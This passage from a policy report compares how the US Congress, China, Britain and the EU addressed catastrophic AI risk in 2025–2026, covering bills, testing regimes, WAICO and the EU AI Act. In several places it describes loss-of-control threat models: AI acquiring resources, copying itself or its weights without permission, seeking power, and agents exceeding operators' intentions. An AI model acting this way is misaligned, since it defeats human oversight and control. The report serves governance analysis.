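Even critics of the accord tended to focus on losses to Americans. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wanted liability and regulation to change a race whose costs "are borne by the American people". This is the externality argument, but it leaves out the costs to people in other countries.

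### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress moved away from the White House's position during the year. On June 4, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft called the Great American AI Act, which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes as combining transparency and audits with a federal override of state laws. On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would require the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits under uniform national standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte aims to "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and keep the United States the global leader.

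By early December there were three stronger proposals, including Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The White House's main request in March had been to override stronger state laws, but none of the three would do so.

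| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release of a model | Government can block it | Needs approval first | Must meet federal standards; government can block it |
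| Limits on the growth of capabilities | No | No | Yes, if the regulator demands them |

The MONITOR Act would create the licensing system that Trump's June order rules out. Hashim and colleagues say the Act would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. Companies might even prefer it to what happened over the summer, since a statute can include deadlines and a right of appeal.

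The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would have government evaluators test a model before the company used it internally, a period that the August framework mostly misses. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability is a standard remedy for an externality, because a company that must pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. But no company could pay for a true catastrophe, and liability would address the international part of the problem only if foreign victims could also claim.

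The draft would also let the regulator set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors and progress may become too fast for people to supervise. The best argument for critics who worry about competition is that the limits would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, so a strict limit would gradually shrink the American lead unless China adopted something similar. Defenders can reply that the regulator would choose how strict to be, and that a country without the legal power to slow its own companies has little to offer in a negotiation over mutual restraint.

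None of the three had become law by December 4. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Duball reports that Trump opposes new federal legislation on AI, so a bill would probably need enough Republican votes to override a veto. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy. If it passed, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months, which means July 2028 even if Congress enacted it in January 2027.

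## Does China put shared risk first?

Chinese leaders have been more willing than the Trump administration to talk about shared danger from AI, though opponents of a legal limit on American AI development tend to assume that China would carry on at full speed. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping publicly warned against losing control of AI. Chinese leaders' priorities look different at home, where the main plans for officials focus on growth, adoption and independence from foreign technology, and the binding rules for companies deal mostly with content. In 2026 the government began preparing rules that could also cover catastrophic risks, but it had not finished them by early November.

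### What China tells other countries

Xi announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) in October 2023, two weeks before China signed the Bletchley declaration. The initiative says that governing AI "bears on the future of humanity" and asks countries to put "equal emphasis on development and security". It asks developers to make AI more predictable and ensure that it "always remains under human control", and asks countries to work together to keep AI away from terrorists.

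The government also used the initiative to oppose "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. It didn't name the United States, but the United States was fairly clearly the target. Washington had tightened its chip controls the day before Xi's announcement, though this is weak evidence that he was responding to them, because he was speaking at a forum planned long in advance.

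Another clause opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in other countries' "social systems". China's proposed "common security" therefore includes protecting governments from foreign influence. This is much broader than shared catastrophic risk, and a government could support it without worrying about catastrophe.

China returned to these themes each July at its World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Shanghai Declaration of 2024 stressed data security and privacy, called for joint action against terrorists who use AI, and backed the United Nations as the main channel for governance. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025, released three days after the White House's plan for global dominance, calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind", in the translation of Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Only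 one of its 13 points is mainly about safety, and it proposes testing systems according to their level of risk and sharing information about threats. Most of the others concern innovation, infrastructure, data and help for developing countries.

The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026) is probably a better guide to what China wants than a summit declaration, since a chair doesn't need dozens of governments to sign. The first of its 15 points is about innovation, and security risks come seventh. In the eighth, the chair asks the world's leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence" and put guardrails on their models, because frontier AI could threaten banking, electricity, telecommunications and transport. This is blunter than anything in the New Delhi declaration of five months earlier, but unlike the Seoul ministers' statement, it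 doesn't mention biological weapons or deceptive models.

Xi opened that conference in person for the first time. In his speech, published as *Full text: Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control", and for measures to "forestall loss of control". He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". Washington justifies its chip controls on national security grounds, so Xi was arguing for shared safety and against American policy in the same speech.

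### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025. A year later, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The United States and the members of the European Union did not sign. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam also signed two weeks later, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

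By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) also reported the ratification. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it still needed two more.

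The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO has four purposes:

- to develop AI that serves people and is available to all
- to expand cooperation and create a "non-discriminatory environment" for AI development
- to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't
- to address AI's risks together.

The agreement also gives WAICO six functions, including training, matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, aligning national rules and technical standards, and building open-source AI. The six don't include testing frontier models or investigating accidents, and WAICO's work covers only civilian AI. WAICO could still adopt common safety rules, but they wouldn't apply to the United States. If members fail to reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can pass a decision. With all 38 founders as members,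 18 votes would be enough at a meeting of 26.

In 2023 China supported talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. WAICO is outside the UN system, and Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) links it to Beijing's ambition to lead on global AI standards and infrastructure. But the UN secretary-general attended the signing, and WAICO's functions include promoting UN work on AI.

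For developing countries, China's offer is more practical than anything in the Bletchley text. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres with six regional and international groups, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system. These are useful, but the weather-warning system does not reduce the risk from dangerous AI models.

### What it tells its own officials

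The State Council, China's cabinet, set the direction in 2017 with its New Generation AI Development Plan. It described AI as a new focus of international competition and wanted China to seize the initiative. China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. Xi said in his 2026 speech that China's core "smart economy" industries had already reached that value, although he may have counted different companies. The State Council also said AI should be safe and controllable, and planned laws and ethical rules to support this.

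The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 promotes the use of AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The State Council set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The policy's short passage on security covers models that nobody can explain, false answers and discrimination. It is fairer to compare the White House's AI Action Plan with AI Plus than with China's speeches abroad, because both are instructions to officials on promoting AI at home. The American plan is more specific about catastrophic risk, because it includes testing AI models for weapons risks and AI Plus has nothing similar.

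Self-reliance features most strongly in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. In the recommendations behind it, the Communist Party's leadership called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips, basic software and other technologies. It also wanted China to take the "commanding heights" of AI applications. The recommendations also cover AI safety, partly as one of several new areas in which the state should strengthen national security.

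| Question | Texts for foreign readers | Texts for Chinese officials |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | AI that benefits every country, under common rules | World leadership by 2030, growth and self-reliance |
| Risks, and whose they are | Terrorism and loss of control, which threaten humanity; exclusion from AI, which threatens developing countries | Dependence on foreign technology, unreliable models and threats to security, mostly for China |
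| Demands on developers | Prudence, guardrails and human control, without penalties | Breakthroughs and wider use; safety duties are in separate rules |
| Offers to other states | Training, open-source AI and membership of WAICO | Cooperation, especially with developing countries |

China can write differently for foreign and domestic audiences without being deceitful, since foreign governments have no reason to help it become self-reliant. Chinese leaders also discuss the dangers of AI among themselves. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, that AI brought unprecedented risks and needed early-warning and emergency systems. At the same meeting he called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software.

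### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's most detailed official account of catastrophic risk comes from a standards committee called TC260, which published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The word *anquan* in the framework's Chinese title means both "safety" and "security", and the committee covers risks ranging from stolen data to AI that seeks power.

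TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* includes two catastrophic risks. The first is that AI could help people without expertise design or obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The second is that future AI could acquire resources and copy itself without permission, seek power and try to take control from humans. The committee described loss of control about as explicitly as the Seoul ministers had four months earlier, and in more dramatic terms.

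Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the new version kept the overall structure but refined its classification of risks and added principles for grading them. The grade depends on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. A model that helps run a national power grid would therefore need stricter controls than the same model in a small company's help desk.

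*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in the new version about loss of control and about people abusing open-source models. The committee made preventing loss of control a governing principle, a substantial change from version 1.0, where loss of control was one entry near the end of a long list. The committee also paid more attention to AI's effect on jobs.

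The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. But the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator, guided the work, and Sheehan and Singer's Carnegie Endowment (2025) article suggests that the framework could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. The official announcement of version 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, presents the framework as a way of carrying out Xi's 2023 initiative.

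The standards have been slower to deal with catastrophe. China's first national standards on AI security covered only current harms, according to *AI Safety in China #21*, a newsletter issue from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. A new standards group first met in March 2026, and its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". *AI Safety in China #26* lists the priorities that TC260 published days later, which include guardrails and the safety of AI agents, but also data protection and human-like chatbots. The newsletter's September 2026 issues report that TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework that month, and that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and to biological risks from AI.

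### What companies have to do

Chinese companies also face binding rules, which are stricter than anything the US federal government has imposed. Since August 2023 a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China has had to go through three steps:

1. It assesses the model's security, usually by following a published standard.
2. It files the results with the provincial office of the CAC, which can test the model itself.
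3. The CAC reviews the filing and adds the service to a public register if it approves.

In practice, a company needs approval before launch, although this is formally a filing system. Caixin Global contrasts this system with the voluntary US federal approach.

The tests mostly measure what a model says. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The list does not include loss of control or help with building a biological weapon. In one test, the company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions.

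Scott Singer, co-author of the Carnegie article, made the same comparison with California in The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). California's law requires companies to plan for AI escaping human control or killing large numbers of people, while China's rules focus more on information control and data protection. A Chinese company can therefore put more effort into compliance than an American rival and still do less to prevent a catastrophe.

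The filing system does have some value for safety. The methods that train a model to refuse political questions can also train it to refuse questions about nerve agents. More importantly, the CAC, unlike American officials, already has a general power to keep a service off the market, so it could add tests for dangerous abilities without a new law.

But the system protects people in China much better than people elsewhere. It applies to services for the mainland public, so it doesn't stop a company from publishing a model's weights abroad. It also exempts models that a company uses only internally. As in the invented example, much of the risk falls on other countries.

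Newer rules go somewhat further. In April 2026 the government introduced ethics reviews for AI research. Official experts must review models that can shape public opinion and "highly autonomous" decision-making systems, unless the project already has regulatory approval (CnTechPost, *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules*, 2026). Reviewing autonomous systems could catch one that might escape control, but the inclusion of models that shape opinion shows how much public opinion still matters to regulators. *China's new AI rules* (Zhao, 2026) describes further measures on agents and human-like AI as a move from broad principles towards detailed, risk-based rules.

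Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that China's Supreme People's Court takes a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so a provider is liable for harm only if it was at fault. According to official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous, which gives companies a reason to control their agents.

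Bigger changes may be coming. On June 29, 2026, a State Council meeting led by Premier Li Qiang called for better AI testing and certification systems. Trivium China read this as a sign that Beijing was preparing to control model releases (*State Council signals AI safety testing regime*, 2026). China already controls the launch of public services, so what matters is what the new tests will measure. Early signs were modest. Two weeks later, Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reported a state-led benchmark for problems such as data leaks and false answers. In November, officials described planned safety standards that would run from development to deployment but gave no timetable, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026).

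China has no general AI law, and Concordia AI saw no rush to pass one in 2025. The government added an AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law that year, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the clause created no new duties.

### Does the government mean it?

Sceptics read China's talk of shared risk as a way to gain influence and weaken American chip controls. The Chinese texts support this reading in many places, because they often combine passages on common security with complaints about exclusive groups and coercive measures. The commentary *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) presents the new body as the alternative to an American approach built on export controls. A country trying to catch up would also naturally want its rival to agree with what a Chinese spokesperson said in June 2026, that AI should not "slide into an arena of confrontation"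 (Xinhua, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation*, 2026).

China also has a commercial interest in promoting its open-source models, WAICO and AI safety. In DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes the popularity of Chinese open-source models as a chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She sees WAICO as another way to do this. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group adds that Beijing treated the safety of large models as a distant, low priority while its own models lagged, but that sounding responsible helps sell them abroad now that they are near the frontier.

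The weakest part of the sceptics' case is the claim that Beijing talks about safety mainly to get American chips. By May 2026 the Trump administration had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese AI companies, yet Beijing was holding up the purchases, according to DigiChina's *Forum: What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing* (2026). The companies wanted the chips, but officials worried about depending on American technology. If getting chips had been the government's main purpose, it would probably have let the sales go through. Beijing might still want access to chip-making machines, or an end to controls that Washington could tighten again.

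Others think officials and scientists have changed their minds. Their best evidence comes from settings where there was little to gain from impressing foreigners. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned three months later that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* found AI safety getting more attention in national security planning that year. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a senior legal scholar proposed letting the central government pause AI that threatens human existence. The government hasn't adopted the proposal, but it shows that the subject is open for discussion.

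Much of this evidence comes from Concordia AI, which wants China to take these risks seriously and so has reason to look for signs that it does. But its newsletters also report slow progress on laws and standards, which makes them more credible. A separate Carnegie Endowment (2025) study cites the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched around the Paris summit as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The study argues that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. A new institution is stronger evidence than a speech, but a government seeking influence also has reason to want an association that represents China abroad.

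Self-interest is a simpler explanation for genuine concern. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in the May forum that Chinese officials first dismissed Anthropic's Mythos model as American hype or an excuse to restrict China's access. They later worried that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China, and leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed. A government with that fear could want agreed limits on cyberattacks even if it didn't care about foreigners. Lee adds that Beijing sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so it will probably regulate them while speeding up their use.

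Even sincere Chinese officials may fear something different from what worries Western researchers. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in the July forum that "controllable", a familiar word in Chinese AI policy, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi isn't known to have used the phrase "loss of control" specifically about AI before 2026, but Arcesati doubts that it shows concern about AI whose goals differ from those of its makers. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers mostly regard AI as powerful but governable. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers now worry about the same four dangers, including loss of control, but officials can mean different things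 by the same words.

China's government can also want influence and be concerned about shared risk at the same time, so a speech that serves both purposes can't show which matters more. A decision that sacrificed one for the other would be better evidence, and the government may have to make one about open-weight models. These are among China's best means of winning influence abroad, but they are also the hardest models to keep safe. If the government stopped companies from publishing the most dangerous ones, it would be giving up some influence for safety. In his July speech, Xi encouraged open source. China introduced new export controls on AI in October, but Concordia AI concluded that they did not mean the end of open-weight models. Arcesati had warned in July that such controls might be meant more to keep Chinese technology from leaking abroad than to improve safety.

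## What did Britain and the European Union keep of their focus on catastrophic risk?

Britain and the European Union both turned towards growth in 2025, but neither gave up its work on the worst risks. British government scientists test whether frontier models could help with weapons or show signs of escaping control, but they can't stop a release. Chinese regulators can, though they test chatbots mostly for political content. Britain still hasn't passed the law its government promised. The European Union put duties on catastrophic risk into law in 2024, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break them.

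### Britain's texts under the four questions

| | White paper, March 2023 | Frontier AI risk paper, October 2023 | AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | Ministers' statements, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Growth, public trust and global leadership in AI | A common basis for discussion at Bletchley | Growth, and a country that makes AI as well as using it | Growth, with stronger defences against AI |
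| Risks, and whose they are | Mostly everyday harms in Britain | Misuse, social harm and loss of control, for everyone | Mainly falling behind, for Britain | Cyberattacks and agents beyond human control, mostly for Britain |
| Demands on developers | Five principles, through existing regulators | None | None specific to frontier models | None in law yet |
| Offers to other states | Work on common standards | Shared evidence | Computing partnerships with like-minded countries | Expertise in checking claims about AI systems |

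The white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, left existing regulators to apply principles such as safety, transparency and fairness in their own fields, without a new law. It mentioned existential risk from artificial general intelligence only in passing, as an unlikely but very harmful possibility for a central government team to watch.

Seven months later, catastrophic risk was a main subject of *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*, which officials published a week before the Bletchley summit. The paper described two ways people could lose control of AI. They might hand over more and more decisions to systems whose goals differ from theirs, or a system might itself work to reduce human control. The officials also thought that companies had too little incentive to invest in reducing risk, which is the externality argument applied to companies instead of countries. But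 this was a discussion paper, and it did not require or recommend any action.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute the next day. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because a government should understand a technology before writing laws about it. The institute grew out of a task force from earlier that year and was to test advanced models, do basic safety research, and share what it learned with other governments, companies and the public. Its founding document described its mission as minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would not act as a regulator or certify any model as safe, and companies could decide whether to give it access to their models.

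### The turn to growth in 2025

Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who had helped organise the Bletchley summit, wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the new Labour government. Most of its 50 recommendations are about growth. Clifford wanted at least a twentyfold increase in public computing power for AI research by 2030, special zones where developers could build data centres faster, and a government unit to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI. He also wanted the government to keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute.

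Clifford recommended that regulators report every year on how they had helped AI-driven innovation and growth. This could work against the white paper's approach, because the same regulators were supposed to apply the safety principle. An official who delays a doubtful product has less to put in such a report and cannot easily list a disaster that never happened as an achievement.

A month later, on February 14, 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. A new team, run jointly with the Home Office, would work on criminal misuse.

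Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and for catastrophic risk that was roughly true. In April 2025 its researchers published a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself and survive on the internet without permission. In July they launched an international fund for alignment research. Both are about loss of control, which the announcement of the new name had barely mentioned.

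The institute's justification for its tests changed more than the tests did. Its founding mission mentioned humanity, while Kyle spoke mainly about protecting British citizens and institutions. Testing whether a model will help with nerve agents is the same under either justification. The difference would matter if the institute found a danger that mostly threatened people abroad, since a body with a national security mission has less reason to spend time on it.

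### The frontier AI law that did not come

In February 2024 Sunak's government accepted that every country would eventually need legislation on AI, once it understood the risks better. In its election manifesto that June, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech in July, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, repeated the aim but didn't include a bill. Kyle later planned to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to give the institute more independence from ministers.

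Ministers then postponed the bill. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that they were reluctant to diverge from the Trump administration, which had just told European governments in Paris that their rules were a burden. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that presented itself as a global leader on regulation but was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover.

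The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) gives the clearest account of what is missing. Published on November 18, it concludes that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and it lists ten gaps. Among them are:

- no definition of how much risk is acceptable
- no legal right for officials to examine a model
- no independent check on companies' safety claims
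- weak controls on what companies do with a model before release
- no duty to report incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a model
- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, as when a company publishes a model's weights.

If AISI found that a new model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, and the company disagreed, AISI could explain its evidence to the company and warn ministers. But no British law on frontier AI would let officials stop the company from releasing the model. It would be worse if the company never sent the model to AISI, because officials would then learn of the danger only when the public did.

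The case for keeping cooperation voluntary is stronger than this suggests. AISI has had access to unreleased models because companies found its scientists useful, and a company facing a regulator might hand over only what the law required. Most leading developers are also based in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, as the committee acknowledges. But Britain could set conditions for selling there, as the EU does. The committee wants to protect voluntary cooperation while adding legal powers, and these aims needn't conflict if the law sets a minimum and AISI keeps offering companies help beyond it.

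### What Britain did in 2026

AISI's tests gave ministers new reasons for concern. In a statement to Parliament on September 7, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) reported that frontier models could be relied on for ever longer cyber tasks, with the maximum length doubling every five months from late 2024 onwards. The newest models were well above this trend. At that rate, the length would increase about 28-fold in two years, roughly the time between the King's Speech and the committee's report, so a law tied to today's abilities could be out of date before it took effect.

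Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, also told Parliament about incidents over the summer, reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, in which agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. The failures that government testers study can therefore happen in their own work, so a testing institute needs containment as good as a laboratory's.

On October 12 the government announced its responses. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) names loss of control as a risk, describing it as autonomous systems evading human oversight. Ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect services such as hospitals and utilities, to address this risk and to have serious incidents and near misses reported. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to AI-agent incidents, which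 could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Two pilot projects had already used frontier AI to find and fix more than a thousand potential flaws in government systems.

Most of this would make Britain harder to hurt, while leaving foreign developers free to build what they like. That is a sensible use of limited influence, but it works better against cyberattacks than engineered pandemics, because a hospital can repair its software before an attack and there is no equivalent repair for a pandemic. Narayan also told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". Companies had promised much the same in Seoul two years earlier, but both the promise and Narayan's appeal leave them to decide whether to release a system.

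AISI's scientists were evaluating the newest models at the time, after working with leading developers and the US government. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute keeps Britain in touch with the two leading AI powers, but that its position is delicate as calls for regulation grow. Its access depends on the goodwill of the US government and the companies, and both could object to a British law.

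### How the EU's AI Act treats systemic risk

The EU came to address catastrophic risk indirectly. The European Commission's original proposal for an AI Act, in 2021, sorted uses of AI by risk, with strict rules for systems that rank job applicants, for example. The Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, later added a chapter on general-purpose models. The law took effect in stages from August 2024.

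The stated purpose of the EU's AI Act covers the single market, the uptake of trustworthy AI, protection of health, safety and rights, and support for innovation. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an introduction to the law, describes it as both addressing AI's risks and positioning Europe "to play a leading role globally".

The chapter on general-purpose models is about systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk that comes from the abilities of the most capable models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread widely through products built on those models. The effect can come from a model's reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition is broader than shared catastrophic risk because it includes threats to rights. It is also narrower because companies have to assess risks "at Union level", which excludes disasters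 that don't affect Europe, though most pandemics would reach Europe.

The Act presumes that a model has the relevant abilities if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. A cluster just large enough to fall under Biden's separate reporting rule could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours at full capacity. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is not dangerous, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Developers therefore gain less by stopping just short of the threshold than they would under a fixed limit.

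A company with such a model has four main duties:

1. It evaluates the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.
2. It assesses and reduces the systemic risks that come from developing, selling or using the model.
3. It records serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, without undue delay.
4. It protects the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

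The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies these duties to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Companies that publish their models' weights are not exempt, whereas the American framework of August 2026 seems to leave out open-weight models. But the Act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it leaves out one of the routes to catastrophe.

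A company that breaks the rules can face a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, enough to pay for a lot of testing but tiny next to the cost of a pandemic. The AI Office's other powers matter more for catastrophic risk. It can demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, and require the company to reduce a risk.

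### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't explain how to assess whether a model might escape control. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code for that purpose, with contributions from companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is only for those whose models carry systemic risk.

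Signatories of that chapter must always examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

They must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. The four risks overlap heavily with those the Seoul ministers and the Chinese standards committee described in 2024.

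The code would require more of the company in the Seoul example, which decided that guiding a beginner through making a pathogen would be intolerable. The company would have to write down measurable levels of ability at which the risk becomes unacceptable and explain its reasons to the AI Office. It would have to test the model and normally bring in independent evaluators. If the risk proved unacceptable, the company could not go ahead until it had reduced that risk, and it might have to restrict or withdraw the model. It would have to report the results to the AI Office before releasing the model, although the code allows a short delay in some cases.

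The code also sets deadlines for a company's first report of a serious incident. The company has two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems.

As in Seoul, each company proposes its own threshold. The Act improves on Seoul because a regulator reads the company's reasoning and can fine the company if its precautions don't meet the Act's requirements.

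Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the early signatories of the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese company was on the first list. The Act binds every provider whether or not it signs, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies.

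Signing the code does not guarantee that a company will be treated as compliant. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only official harmonised standards create a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

### A programme about competitiveness

The Commission was promoting AI while it was writing these rules. Its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 aimed to make Europe a global leader in AI through large computing centres, better access to data, training, wider use of AI and simpler rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, who also oversees the AI Office, said when she presented the plan that "the global race for AI is far from over". She was describing AI as a race, as Washington did, though in gentler terms.

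The Apply AI Strategy followed in October. It encouraged companies and public bodies to consider AI first when looking for a solution, and to favour European products, especially in government. The Commission also planned an initiative to bring Europe's leading developers together to build frontier models. Both texts present dependence on foreign technology as the main danger. They contain few expectations of frontier developers on catastrophic risk beyond the AI Act, and their plans for implementing the Act focus largely on making compliance easier.

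In a third step, the European Commission proposed amending the Act itself on November 19, 2025, in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). An "omnibus" is a law that changes several others at once. The Commission wanted to delay the rules for high-risk uses until companies had technical standards to follow. Critics feared that the EU had begun to dismantle its AI law.

### What the EU changed in 2026

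The European Parliament approved the final version of the amendments on June 16, 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its announcement of the vote, *AI Act* (2026), describes the aim as helping companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. The Council agreed on June 29. The amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

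| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
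| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change the articles on systemic risk, their enforcement or the related fines. Its only change to the chapter on general-purpose models is that the Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, though it must still assess whether the code is adequate and publish the result. National Law Review lists the duties for the largest models among the rules that the EU did not delay.

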